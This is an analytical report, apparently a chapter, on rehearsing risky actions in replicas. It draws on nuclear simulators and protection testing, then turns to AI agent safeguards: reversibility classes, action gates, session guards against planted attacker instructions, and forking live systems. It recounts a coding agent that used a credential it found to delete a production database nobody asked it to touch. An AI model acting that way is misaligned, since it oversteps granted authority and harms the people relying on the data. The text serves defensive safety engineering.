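A full-scope simulator reproduces the control room of a particular plant, with the same panels, switches and alarms. A computer calculates how the reactor and its machinery would respond. ANSI/ANS's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), the current US standard, sets criteria for what such a simulator must cover and how well it must perform.

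To check steady operation, engineers set the simulator to the plant's power level and compare the readings. The standard's 1985 edition allowed a difference of 2 percent for critical parameters, such as those that feed the safety systems, and 10 percent for others. If the plant's coolant pressure is 155 bar, a simulator reading of about 152 to 158 bar would pass. That edition also required the simulated values to drift by no more than 2 percent during an hour at full power.

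Rapid changes, which engineers call transients, are harder to check. Plants keep records of the trips and pump failures they have had, but few have had a serious accident. Where there are no records, engineers compare the simulator with calculations or fall back on expert judgement. For certain scenario tests with no plant data or predictions, the NRC expects experts to confirm at least that important readings moved in the right direction and that the simulator produced every expected alarm and automatic action, and no unexpected ones. The NRC does not accept this method for the standard's steady-state and transient tests.

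That check can miss large errors. For example, an event might lower the real pressure from 155 to 140 bar, with an alarm set at 130. A simulator that shows the pressure falling to 120 bar fails, because it sounds an alarm that the plant would not. A simulator that shows it falling only to 150 bar passes, even though it reproduces just a third of the true drop. The evidence for a simulator therefore tends to be weakest for the rare events that people most want to rehearse.

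A simulator must also be updated as its plant changes. If trainees use a simulator for the reactor-control practice required for a licence, US rules require its core model to match the plant's most recent fuel load. Fuel behaves differently as it burns, so last year's model may respond too strongly or too weakly when the control rods move.

Operators need simulators more as plants become more reliable, because a plant that runs steadily between refuellings gives its crew fewer chances to learn from real events (foreword to the standard, ANSI/ANS, 2018). Crews commonly practise a planned start-up or shutdown on the simulator shortly before doing it. The NRC's guide recommends trying out operating and emergency procedures before fuel loading, which can expose a missing step or an instruction that the crew cannot follow in time.

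This is like rehearsing an AI agent's actions, except that a human crew performs them. The written procedure limits how far the live execution can differ from the rehearsal, because it fixes the order of the steps and the readings required before each one. If the crew departs from the procedure, both the crew and the supervisor know it.

### Thousands of simulated accidents

Operators can practise a few dozen accidents in a simulator, but automatic protection systems can be tested against many more because a computer can generate the accidents and check the responses.

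Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system, and its regulator wanted unusually strong evidence. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to connect a representative set of the equipment to a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. The harness played trajectories, which are signals that change over time as they would in a real event. In *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, Welbourne lists this testing as evidence alongside independent reviews, code analysis, and a demonstration that the program in the machine matched the one the programmers had written. The whole effort took about 250 person-years for some 100,000 lines of code. At Darlington in Canada, engineers used randomly generated trajectories to demonstrate about 10,000 successful trips.

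Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) ran 10,000 different tests on the digital system that controls and protects an experimental water loop in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They describe the work in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*.

The team took its accidents from the reactor's existing risk assessment, which lists combinations of failures that would require the system to act. Thirteen probability models then varied details such as when a failure occurred and how a component failed. For each case, a program called RELAP5 calculated the pressure, temperature and flow in the loop over time. An automated platform fed these values to the control system as sensor signals and recorded when that system tripped.

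Expected outputs are fairly easy to produce for a protection system. It usually compares a measurement with a limit, so the simulated curve shows when the trip should come. If the simulated pressure crosses a limit of 160 bar after 12 seconds, a trip at 5 seconds or no trip at all is wrong, and a computer can detect either error without an expert reviewing the run.

None of the 10,000 cases exposed a defect in the system's logic or a random hardware failure. The team could not reproduce one apparent failure and traced it to the test equipment. A few trips came early or late, probably because the modules that convert between electrical signals and numbers were slightly inaccurate. If a module read half a bar high, the system would trip half a second early with pressure rising by one bar per second, and five seconds early at a tenth of that rate.

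The discrepancies thus came from the connections around the software, which a test of the software alone would have missed. The method treats the system as a black box, so it counts wrong outputs whatever their cause. Its main weakness is that its test accidents come from the risk assessment. If the assessment leaves out a combination of failures, or RELAP5 calculates the wrong pressures for one, a perfect score doesn't show whether the system would respond correctly to that combination.

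Engineers also can't be sure that they have set the right boundaries for their tests. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report by a UK study group, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. During launch, the software encountered conditions it wasn't designed for. The requirements can also be wrong. Welbourne cites informal reports that, after handover, about as many defects come from the requirements as from their implementation.

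The number of tests needed depends on how low a probability of failure they must support, and companies and regulators have disagreed about that number. For the protection system of the UK EPR, the design used at Hinkley Point C, the suppliers proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and a study of whether to run 50,000 on a simulator, but the regulator, ONR, still expected 50,000.

This kind of test campaign is harder to apply to learned agents for two reasons. First, the expected outputs are hard to generate. A computer can work out when a pressure crosses 160 bar, but no simple rule gives the right result for 10,000 variations of "delete the inactive accounts". Second, a failure that disappears on a rerun is harder to interpret. Chu and colleagues explain that ordinary software fails in the same way whenever the same triggering conditions return, so such a failure suggests a problem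 outside the software. Even for ordinary software this conclusion needs care, because the conditions include the system's internal state, which a rerun may not restore exactly. The conclusion is wrong for a language model, because a model that deletes the wrong account once in 50 runs will get the rerun right 98 percent of the time.

### Why testing is never the only barrier

Even a very successful test campaign cannot demonstrate the reliability that nuclear safety requires of protection as a whole. Welbourne notes that some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can occur up to ten times a year, while regulators typically want all releases of radioactivity together to occur less than once in a million years. Protection against such a fault can therefore fail no more than about once in ten million demands. But because of human error in design, manufacture and operation,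 nobody can justify claiming a failure rate lower than about one in 10,000 to 100,000 demands for any single system.

Adding identical channels does not protect against a faulty program. A protection system normally has three or four channels that vote, so one broken sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. But if all the channels run the same faulty program, they will make the same mistake and the vote will not catch it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

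They respond with diversity, which means protecting against the same fault in different ways. For example, a plant can stop its reactor by dropping the control rods or by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the coolant. At Sizewell B, a computer-based primary system was to handle every fault, while a second, hard-wired system without computers covered the more likely ones, according to a minister in Hansard (1989). The target was one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer system and one in 10,000 for the hard-wired one, according to the UK study group. If the two fail independently, both will fail in one in ten million demands, the figure Welbourne's arithmetic requires.

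That calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If the same cause also disables the secondary system in one of every hundred primary failures, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. The Independent reported that official advisers worried at the time that Sizewell B's software was too complex to be free of hidden faults and that the second system would not provide enough back-up. The designers of later plants have had to show in detail that their second line of defence works. EDF Energy's *Adequacy of UK EPR Design Regarding Functional Diversity* examines, for each frequent fault, whether a different line of defence copes when the first is lost.

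People can easily overestimate how different two systems are. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to rely on different programming languages, design teams or suppliers as proof of diversity. Teams that work from the same requirements can make the same mistakes. The warning applies at least as strongly when one language model checks the actions of another. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, and an instruction planted by an attacker may mislead both.

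UK regulators also look for physical and functional separation between control and protection. If the two share a sensor and it sticks, the control system may drive the reactor towards a limit while the protection system fails to detect the problem. Separation also lets engineers concentrate their most demanding tests on protection and hold control to a lower standard, because the protection system does not depend on the control system working correctly.

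Engineers have to know how badly a control failure could strain the protection system. The UK study group's report describes a simple way to find out. Analysts assume that the control system's outputs fail in the worst possible combination, then check that the protection system can still handle the result. This method doesn't require predicting what the controller will do, so it transfers well to a learned agent, whose behaviour nobody can specify. An operator can work out what would happen if the agent used all its permissions in the most damaging way, then remove or guard those that could lead to unacceptable results.

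Some barriers do not depend on software decisions. In many reactors, electrical equipment holds the control rods above the core, and the rods fall into it when the power is cut. The motors that withdraw the rods have a maximum speed that software cannot override. In most power reactors, hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which slows the chain reaction. Comparable barriers for an AI agent would be a database backup it cannot access or a payment account that holds only one day's budget.

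Tripping a reactor stops the chain reaction and gives the crew time to think, although the fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling. Protection engineers can therefore accept some unnecessary trips in exchange for fewer missed ones. In the runtime assurance used on aircraft, by contrast, the fallback controller has to keep the plane flying. Many computer operations are more like the reactor, since a deletion or payment can usually wait.

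### Reactor twins and learned controllers

Digital twins and machine learning are safer to try on research reactors than in power stations, because research reactors produce far less heat. Purdue University's PUR-1, a small reactor with fully digital controls, has supplied the data for several such projects. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Solution of Point Kinetics Equations for a Nuclear Reactor Digital Twin*, Prantikos, Tsoukalas and Heifetz (2022) trained a neural network to solve the equations that describe how the reactor's neutron population changes during start-up, but the network did not operate the reactor.

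Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University built a digital twin of the university's AGN-201 reactor, which runs at a few watts. The twin received live measurements and predicted how the reactor should behave, so that a mismatch could reveal a fault or an undeclared use. This twin too only monitored the reactor and gave advice, so an error in it could not directly move a control rod, though false reassurance could still lead people to overlook a real problem.

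Learned controllers have gone further in fusion research, where they have operated real machines. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator and then ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes without further training on the real machine.

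The arrangement had some of the features of a staged test. TCV's ordinary controller formed each plasma and handed it over to the network at a set time. During training, the researchers steered the network away from conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, so it learned to stay roughly within the range where the simulator had been validated. Failure also had milder consequences than it would in a power reactor, because a TCV plasma lasts only a few seconds and losing one generally means waiting for the next attempt.

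Two years later, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, reported experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They trained one network on past experiments to predict, up to 300 milliseconds ahead, a disturbance that can end a plasma. Another network learned to avoid the disturbance by adjusting the heating power and the plasma's shape. This controller also acted on the real plant, but indirectly. It chose targets, and the machine's conventional control system worked out the commands for individual magnets and heaters, within limits set by people. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a project to develop learned control for the SPARC tokamak. Because SPARC was still under construction, the work had to begin in simulation.

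These results don't transfer directly to fission reactors. A tokamak plasma goes out when control fails, whereas a fission core keeps producing heat after it shuts down and contains radioactive material that must not escape. But the experiments show that a controller trained in a replica can work on a real machine when the replica is good, the network stays fixed, and a failed attempt does little harm.

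Regulators have been more cautious about fission. The UK study group had already advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems, because they could behave unpredictably and people could not readily validate their recommendations. Even for software that only advises, the group wanted operators to have a way to check the advice before acting on it, because wrong advice during an accident could lead them to defeat a correct protective action.

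An NRC review found the agency's rules flexible enough to accommodate AI in general. The official who described the review warned that it was harder to check whether an AI system's decisions can be explained, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reported gaps in the NRC's guidance, including on start-up testing. If AI became part of a safety system, the operator would be expected to test it fully, including how it malfunctions and whether it fails safely. The existing guides to control-room conditions pose a different problem for autonomous operation because they assume that people are present.

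Regulators in the US, UK and Canada published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in September 2024. The NRC has since begun working with French and German bodies to turn such principles into practical regulation. *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, a 2026 opinion piece from Fierce Network, criticised the NRC for still having no AI-specific rules. A later Fierce Network piece welcomed the agency's new research on evaluating adaptive systems before anyone trusts them with safety-critical work.

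Companies that want to use AI in reactors have their own reasons to keep people involved. At the NRC's 2026 conference, the chief engineer of eVinci, Westinghouse's planned microreactor, was due to speak on how a human in the loop allows faster deployment, according to the programme for NRC's *Me, Myself, and AI*. If a person must approve each action, the developer may have less to prove about the AI. But that person then becomes one of the barriers, and needs enough time and independent information to notice when the AI's advice is wrong.

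## Deciding which agent actions need a rehearsal

A person who must approve every agent action soon has little time to examine each one, and rehearsing every action in a replica would be even slower. Operators need a way to identify which actions are worth rehearsing. They also have to allow for dangerous actions that nobody planned, like the one that hit a small software company in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

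PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the PocketOS production database that those companies depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

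An agent's real authority includes every credential it can read, whatever the owner meant the credential for. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could do anything else. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it gave access to the whole account. When some critics suggested that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

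The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data that weekend. Its chief executive said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Before that, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, while rental companies had customers arriving on Saturday and no record of their bookings.

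Nobody planned this deletion, so nobody would have scheduled a rehearsal of it. A checkpoint on the agent's approved tools could also have missed it, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway from the command line. Only a check on all outgoing requests could have diverted the request to a replica.

Even then, the result would have depended on what the replica contained. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a replica that covered only staging would have shown a test volume disappearing, apparently as intended, and the rehearsal would have passed. To expose the mistake, the replica needed to include the production database and show which volume that database used. Staging was itself a replica, and the loss happened because an action taken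 there reached production.

### Degrees of reversibility

The agent couldn't reverse the deletion because it had no copy of the data and no access to Railway's disaster backups, but Railway could. Because reversibility depends on the actor, Waghmare and Sufi use a five-class scale that grades an action by what the actor can do about it afterwards.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested default |
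|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a customer's record | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts the earlier state back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
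| R3, hard to recover | Help from another person, an outside process, or effort with no clear limit | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Sending private records to a stranger | Never act alone |

The PocketOS deletion looked like R4 given what Crane knew that Saturday, though in hindsight it belongs in R3. An operator should assume the worse class until they have confirmed that a backup exists and that someone can restore it. Waghmare and Sufi do the same with any tool call that their classifier doesn't recognise.

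Exact restoration needs a record, authority and no outside observers, and a backup supplies only the record. When an agent emails a salary list to the wrong person, the company's copy is still intact, so a backup has nothing to restore. The recipient, however, now knows the salaries and can pass them on. The scheme therefore doesn't let an operator lower the class of a disclosure by saving a copy first.

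*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scale but counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't make recipients forget a salary list. The class of an email therefore depends on what the agent sends and to whom, not just on which tool it uses.

Having an undo command also doesn't show that an action can skip rehearsal. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy after somebody else had edited it, they erased that person's work every time. In another test, they undid the creation of a database table by deleting the table, which also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the starting state would have made the undo look like a perfect recovery.

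### Labels on real tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. In the registry, 62.1 percent of the tools are in R0, 5.8 percent in R1, 3.4 percent in R2, 7.3 percent in R3 and 21.5 percent in R4.

Agents seem to use irreversible tools much less often than that last figure suggests, because the registry counts each tool once, however often it is used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted each use, and estimates that only 0.8 percent of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly work on files they can restore. Anthropic also had Claude classify the calls, looking at each one in isolation. Still, if the estimate is roughly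 right, irreversible calls are rare enough for an operator to examine most of them closely.

The protocol already lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of the results differed from the class in the registry. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a more lenient one for 33. If an operator wanted to approve everything from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would let through 20 tools that need approval under the registry's classes and stop 41 that don't.

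These disagreements don't show that the hints are wrong, because the conversion can never produce R2, so every comparable R2 tool counts as a disagreement, and the registry is itself a draft written with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry, and nearly all the others were stricter than the registry's. An operator can use such labels for a first sort, but should check any that would let an agent act alone.

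### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a recovery path before it allows a tool call. Someone who knows the business first writes rules for which tools undo or compensate for which others, and under what conditions. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of steps to recover from it. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

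A rule for exact reversal can score 1, while an effect on the outside world scores 0. For compensation, POLAR multiplies the author's confidence in the rule by the share of value that compensation preserves. If the confidence is 0.9 and cancelling a booking loses a tenth of its value, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and POLAR allows the call. If cancelling loses a fifth, the score is 0.72, and POLAR blocks the call.

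Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. With POLAR, average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but one of the stronger models fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks. On the retail tasks, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are often entitled to.

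Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for reversals. The airline's rules contained no exact reversals, so a version of POLAR restricted to exact reversals refused almost every change. It gained 0.087, about as much as the full version's 0.080 in the same set of tests. Refusing most changes may help a weak agent whether or not the system searches for a way to undo them. The scores also measure task completion and don't show how much harm was prevented.

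POLAR never runs the recovery sequence it finds, so an incorrect rule can still produce an approval. An operator could test the rule in a replica by carrying out the action, letting a simulated colleague make a further change, running the undo, and checking that the action's effects are gone and the colleague's change remains. This might be the most useful rehearsal for an action in R1 or R2, because the action's safety depends on the undo working.

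### Severity, and chains of small steps

If reversibility were the only test, a five-dollar refund would need a rehearsal just as a five-million-dollar payment would. Some harmful actions would also go ahead without one because they can be reversed. An agent that switches off a hospital's appointment system can switch it back on an hour later, but patients may have missed treatment by then.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by the harm it would do. In the paper's example, a search that the agent can repeat and a transfer that nobody can reverse each have a 20 percent chance of error. A gate based only on the model's confidence treats them alike. After weighing probability and harm, CASEL uses reversibility to decide which checks are available.

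In a simulation with a fixed budget for checking, a gate based on confidence let serious errors into 14.75 percent of tasks, compared with 7.02 percent for CASEL. A simpler gate, which ranked actions by probability times consequence and gave the riskiest the strongest check available, did slightly better at 5.82 percent, but it sent 45 percent more actions to a person for approval. When Zhang and colleagues limited CASEL to one kind of check, its error rate rose to 15.53 percent, so choosing a suitable check mattered as much as choosing the right actions. The effectiveness of each check was an assumption, including that a sandbox removes 85 percent of errors. The results therefore compare ways of allocating checks and do not measure how well a real sandbox would work.

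CASEL never sandboxes irreversible actions and sends the most serious ones to a person instead. This rule makes sense for a bank transfer if the bank offers no test system. It is too strict for a deletion, because the operator can rehearse the deletion on a copy of the data or give the agent a shadow state, a private copy that holds the agent's changes until someone approves them.

A gate that checks one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose an agent reads a customer file and then opens a web page whose address contains the customer's details. Each step looks like reading, but together they send the details to whoever runs the website, and no one can get them back. Mistakes can build up too. A DevOps engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions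 based on it.

Waghmare and Sufi respond with a session guard. Once an agent has read any data, the guard raises any later call to R4 if it could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 949 of which contained planted instructions from a simulated attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of those 949 runs, and the researchers could link it to a particular action in 29 of the 47. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29, while a rule requiring confirmation before every write would have stopped it in 18.

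The extra protection added few interruptions. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. But both would have interrupted ordinary work often. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs that succeeded would have finished without a request for approval. An operator who ran a full rehearsal for each request would do so in about 85 percent of those successful runs, so reversibility classes alone aren't enough to decide which actions to rehearse.

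The replay has other limits. All 11 additional catches depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak. The recordings come from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody reran the agents to see what they would do after a refusal. The replay shows where the guard would have paused, but not how much harm it would have prevented.

Zhang and colleagues tried handling long chains of actions by giving each task a total risk budget. With the same amount of checking, the share of tasks with a serious error rose from 7.02 to 11.82 percent. Once a task had used up its budget, every later step was checked, so much of the effort went to steps with little to lose. A rule that targets a particular combination of actions, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside address, probably uses the effort better.

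### When a rehearsal is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of such errors that a rehearsal would catch in time, and *C* the cost of rehearsing. Rehearse when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

*L* should include the harm done before recovery, such as PocketOS's lost Saturday. *C* includes computing, staff time, delay, and the value lost when the rehearsal wrongly stops a good action. The following example applies the rule to three actions, using invented figures.

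| | Routine file edit | Bulk deletion | Payment run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Loss if wrong, *L* | $10 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of errors caught, *d* | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Expected loss avoided | $0.40 | $800 | $500 |
| Cost of rehearsing, *C* | $2 | $100 | $200 |
| Rehearse? | No | Yes | Yes |

The file edit is the most likely to go wrong, but it isn't worth rehearsing because someone can restore the old version in a few minutes. To rehearse the deletion, an engineer restores a copy of the database, runs the commands there and checks what they deleted.

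In the payment run, a rehearsal can reveal duplicate invoices and misplaced decimal points, but not that a fraudster has sent in new bank details for a real supplier, because a simulated bank will accept any valid account number. That is why *d* is only 50 percent. A successful rehearsal still leaves $500 of expected loss, which may justify a different check, such as phoning every supplier whose details have changed.

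If *d* is zero, a rehearsal is worthless however large the possible loss. At PocketOS, *d* would have been zero if the replica had covered only staging. The operator therefore has to consider which errors the replica could reveal as well as how dangerous the action is.

Few operators know *p* accurately, but they can work out how high it must be for a rehearsal to be worthwhile. For the deletion, that threshold is $100 ÷ (0.8 × $50,000), or 0.25 percent, so a rehearsal is worthwhile if the agent gets such deletions wrong more than once in 400 attempts. It is much easier to judge whether the error rate exceeds that threshold than whether it is 1 or 3 percent. Proving that an agent can safely skip checks takes far more evidence. Even with 40,000 simulated records, Zhang and colleagues couldn't certify an average loss below 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the actions that their system let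 through directly, although the true average was 0.0035.

Making the action easier to reverse is sometimes cheaper than rehearsing it. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after they were deleted through its dashboard, but not after they were deleted through the interface that the agent used. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for that interface a week after the incident. Suppose such a delay reduces the loss from the bulk deletion to $1,000 when someone notices the mistake in time, and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody does. The average loss from a mistake is then $5,900, and a rehearsal avoids about $94 of expected loss, slightly less than its cost. If that chance is 20 percent, a rehearsal avoids about $173, which is more than its cost.

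Averages are a poor guide when one error could destroy the company, because the company wouldn't survive to benefit from later successes. An operator can address this by requiring a check for every action that could lose more than a set amount, whatever the calculation gives. Attackers can also make the estimate of *p* too low. An agent that makes a mistake once in a thousand ordinary payments may make one every time it reads a certain planted instruction, so payments based on text from outsiders need a separate, higher estimate.

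### When the harm depends on other people

The rule gives the least reason to rehearse actions whose harm depends on how people outside the system respond. Suppose an agent is about to tell 50,000 customers that prices will rise. A rehearsal can show that the message goes to the right addresses, each customer's name is correct and the attachment opens. These checks are worthwhile because sending the message to the wrong list may be the worst outcome. But the replica contains no customers, so it can't show how many will cancel or whether a newspaper will pick up the story.

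The same is true of an offer in a negotiation, a public accusation against a supplier, or a large order on a stock exchange. A market simulator can replay yesterday's prices, but yesterday's traders weren't reacting to this order. An operator could have language models play the customers or traders, and this might reveal an insulting sentence. But the models' reactions are predictions, and the operator usually can't check them against a record of how real people responded to the same message.

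For these actions, *d* is high for mechanical errors and close to zero for errors of judgement, so an operator should estimate the two separately. An effect outbox, which holds outgoing messages until someone approves them, lets a person who knows the recipients read the text before it is sent. The company could also send the announcement to 50 customers first. That would produce real reactions and limit the damage, but it would be a live trial, and the company couldn't take the message back from those 50 customers.

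## Building a replica of the systems an agent acts on

An agent needs somewhere to rehearse an action, so operators usually copy the live system or find a substitute for it. They have no equations for a company's customer database like the ones aircraft engineers can write for a wing and reuse for years, and the database's contents may change every minute. The table lists four kinds of replica, starting with the one that contains the most of the live system.

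| Replica | What it contains | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview or dry run | The live tool and its current data | Very little, if the tool offers one | Effects outside the tool, and often later steps |
| Fork of live state | The real programs, files and data at one moment | Copying time, memory and storage | Other organisations' systems |
| Digital twin of a network or plant | Rebuilt machines, or equations fed with sensor data | Building it and keeping it up to date | Whatever the builders simplified or didn't know about |
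| Service imitated by a language model | A description of the service | A model call for each reply | The service's actual data and rules |

### Previews offered by the tool

Some tools can show what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, a program that manages cloud servers, has a plan command that lists everything it would create, change or destroy. An operator can save the plan, read it and then apply that same plan, so rehearsing a change this way takes very little work.

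Most databases offer something similar through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. To preview the deletion of 400 inactive accounts, an operator opens a transaction, runs the delete commands, counts the missing rows in each table, and cancels the transaction. The commands run on the live database, so all its rules apply, including any that would also delete a customer's invoices. However, the database may lock the affected rows until the transaction ends, which makes other users wait.

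A preview covers only what its tool controls. If deleting an account also triggers a program that emails the customer, cancelling the transaction won't recall the email. A dry run that only lists changes can't show how later steps would go, because the changes those steps depend on haven't happened.

Previews also need access to the live system, where leaving out one option can turn a dry run into a live execution. Having a separate program add that option to every command is safer than relying on the agent to include it.

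### Forking a live system

A fork is a copy of a running system that starts in the same state as the original and then changes separately. Copying a large system in full is slow, so most designs use copy-on-write, in which the two versions initially share everything in memory and on disk. When one version changes a page of memory, typically 4 kilobytes, it gets its own copy of that page and the other keeps the old one. If a program holds 8 gigabytes in memory and a rehearsal changes 100 megabytes of it, the fork needs only about 100 megabytes of extra memory.

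A fork runs the real programs on the real data, so it can reproduce undocumented rules and faults. But the copy has to include everything the agent's work depends on. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loads data into a Python program, inspects the layout of a database and then tries other layouts. If the operator forks only the database, the program's memory can hold outdated details of the tables.

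Forking only the program leaves the copy connected to the original database, so a deletion meant as a trial removes real records. The fork therefore has to include the database, and the copied program has to connect to the copied database.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the operator restores only the report, it no longer matches the database.

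Even a complete copy can be wrong if its parts come from different moments. Suppose a script is deleting 400 accounts and keeps count in a file. The operator copies the database after 200 deletions, then copies the file a second later, when the count has reached 210. In the replica, the script resumes at account 211, so ten accounts survive that the live script would have deleted. An engineer could spend hours looking for a fault in the script when the copying caused the error.

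Planarian, the system built by Guo and colleagues, avoids this by stopping the agent's activity while it captures everything:

1. It waits for any tool calls in progress to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes all the processes in the agent's sandbox.
3. It saves the processes' memory and takes a snapshot of the files.
4. It records how far the agent has got in its sequence of calls to remote services.
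5. It unfreezes the processes, and it accepts the result as a restore point only if every capture succeeded.

Planarian can't freeze a remote service unless the service supports it. For services that don't, its consistency guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses there. That assumption is often false for a shared customer database.

Connections need separate treatment because a fork may contain only one end of them. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) forks an entire desktop, including its windows, browser sessions and clipboard, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It rebuilds connections between programs on the same desktop, such as a browser and a local helper. It closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't safely treat two copies as the same client. Each copy then has to reconnect, which also gives the operator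 a chance to refuse the connection.

### How long a fork takes

Several systems published in 2026, including Chkpt (Ang and colleagues), can fork a running environment in a few seconds or less. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the system they describe in *TimeTravelContainer* on chip-design software, which keeps gigabytes of data in memory. Some of the comparisons below use CRIU, a standard Linux tool that saves running programs to disk and restores them.

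| System | What it copied | Time | Alternative in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chkpt | Files only | 66 milliseconds, whatever their size | 11.21 seconds for 2 GB, using containers |
| Chkpt | 1 GB of memory and files | 1.46 seconds | 8.84 seconds, using CRIU |
| TimeTravelContainer | A chip-design session with about 119,000 cells | 1.03 seconds | 86.5 seconds to save and reload |
| TimeTravelContainer | A chip-design session with about 719,000 cells | 3.01 seconds | 185.7 seconds to save and reload |
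| TClone | A desktop, with 16 copies running at once | About 10 seconds | More than 50 seconds, using CRIU |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the teams copied different things on different machines. TimeTravelContainer's large advantage is over the design program's own save and reload functions, so it isn't evidence that the system is faster than other ways of forking.

Copies also use more memory as they diverge. Immediately after forking, six copies of the larger chip design used 14.0 gigabytes in TimeTravelContainer, compared with 50.1 for six separate sessions. After each copy had run checks and made edits, the totals rose to 40.9 and 62.4 gigabytes. An operator has to allow for the memory the copies will need by the end of a rehearsal.

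Guo and colleagues measured how much time Planarian's regular snapshots added to whole tasks. The snapshots added 1 percent on nine system-administration tasks and less than 3 percent on 16 software-operations tasks, compared with 20 and 59 percent for full snapshots. Planarian hides much of the delay by taking snapshots while the agent waits for its language model to reply, so it would hide less with a faster model.

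Databases were harder to fork quickly. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems, including PostgreSQL and several designed for forking, on tasks in which an agent makes many copies and compares them. None completed the benchmark, and many took seconds or minutes to create a copy. Neon, one of the five, finished only 3 percent of a 1,000-step search because it limits the number of simultaneous copies. Rehearsing a deletion may need only one copy, so that limit matters less, and a one-minute wait is usually acceptable before an irreversible action.

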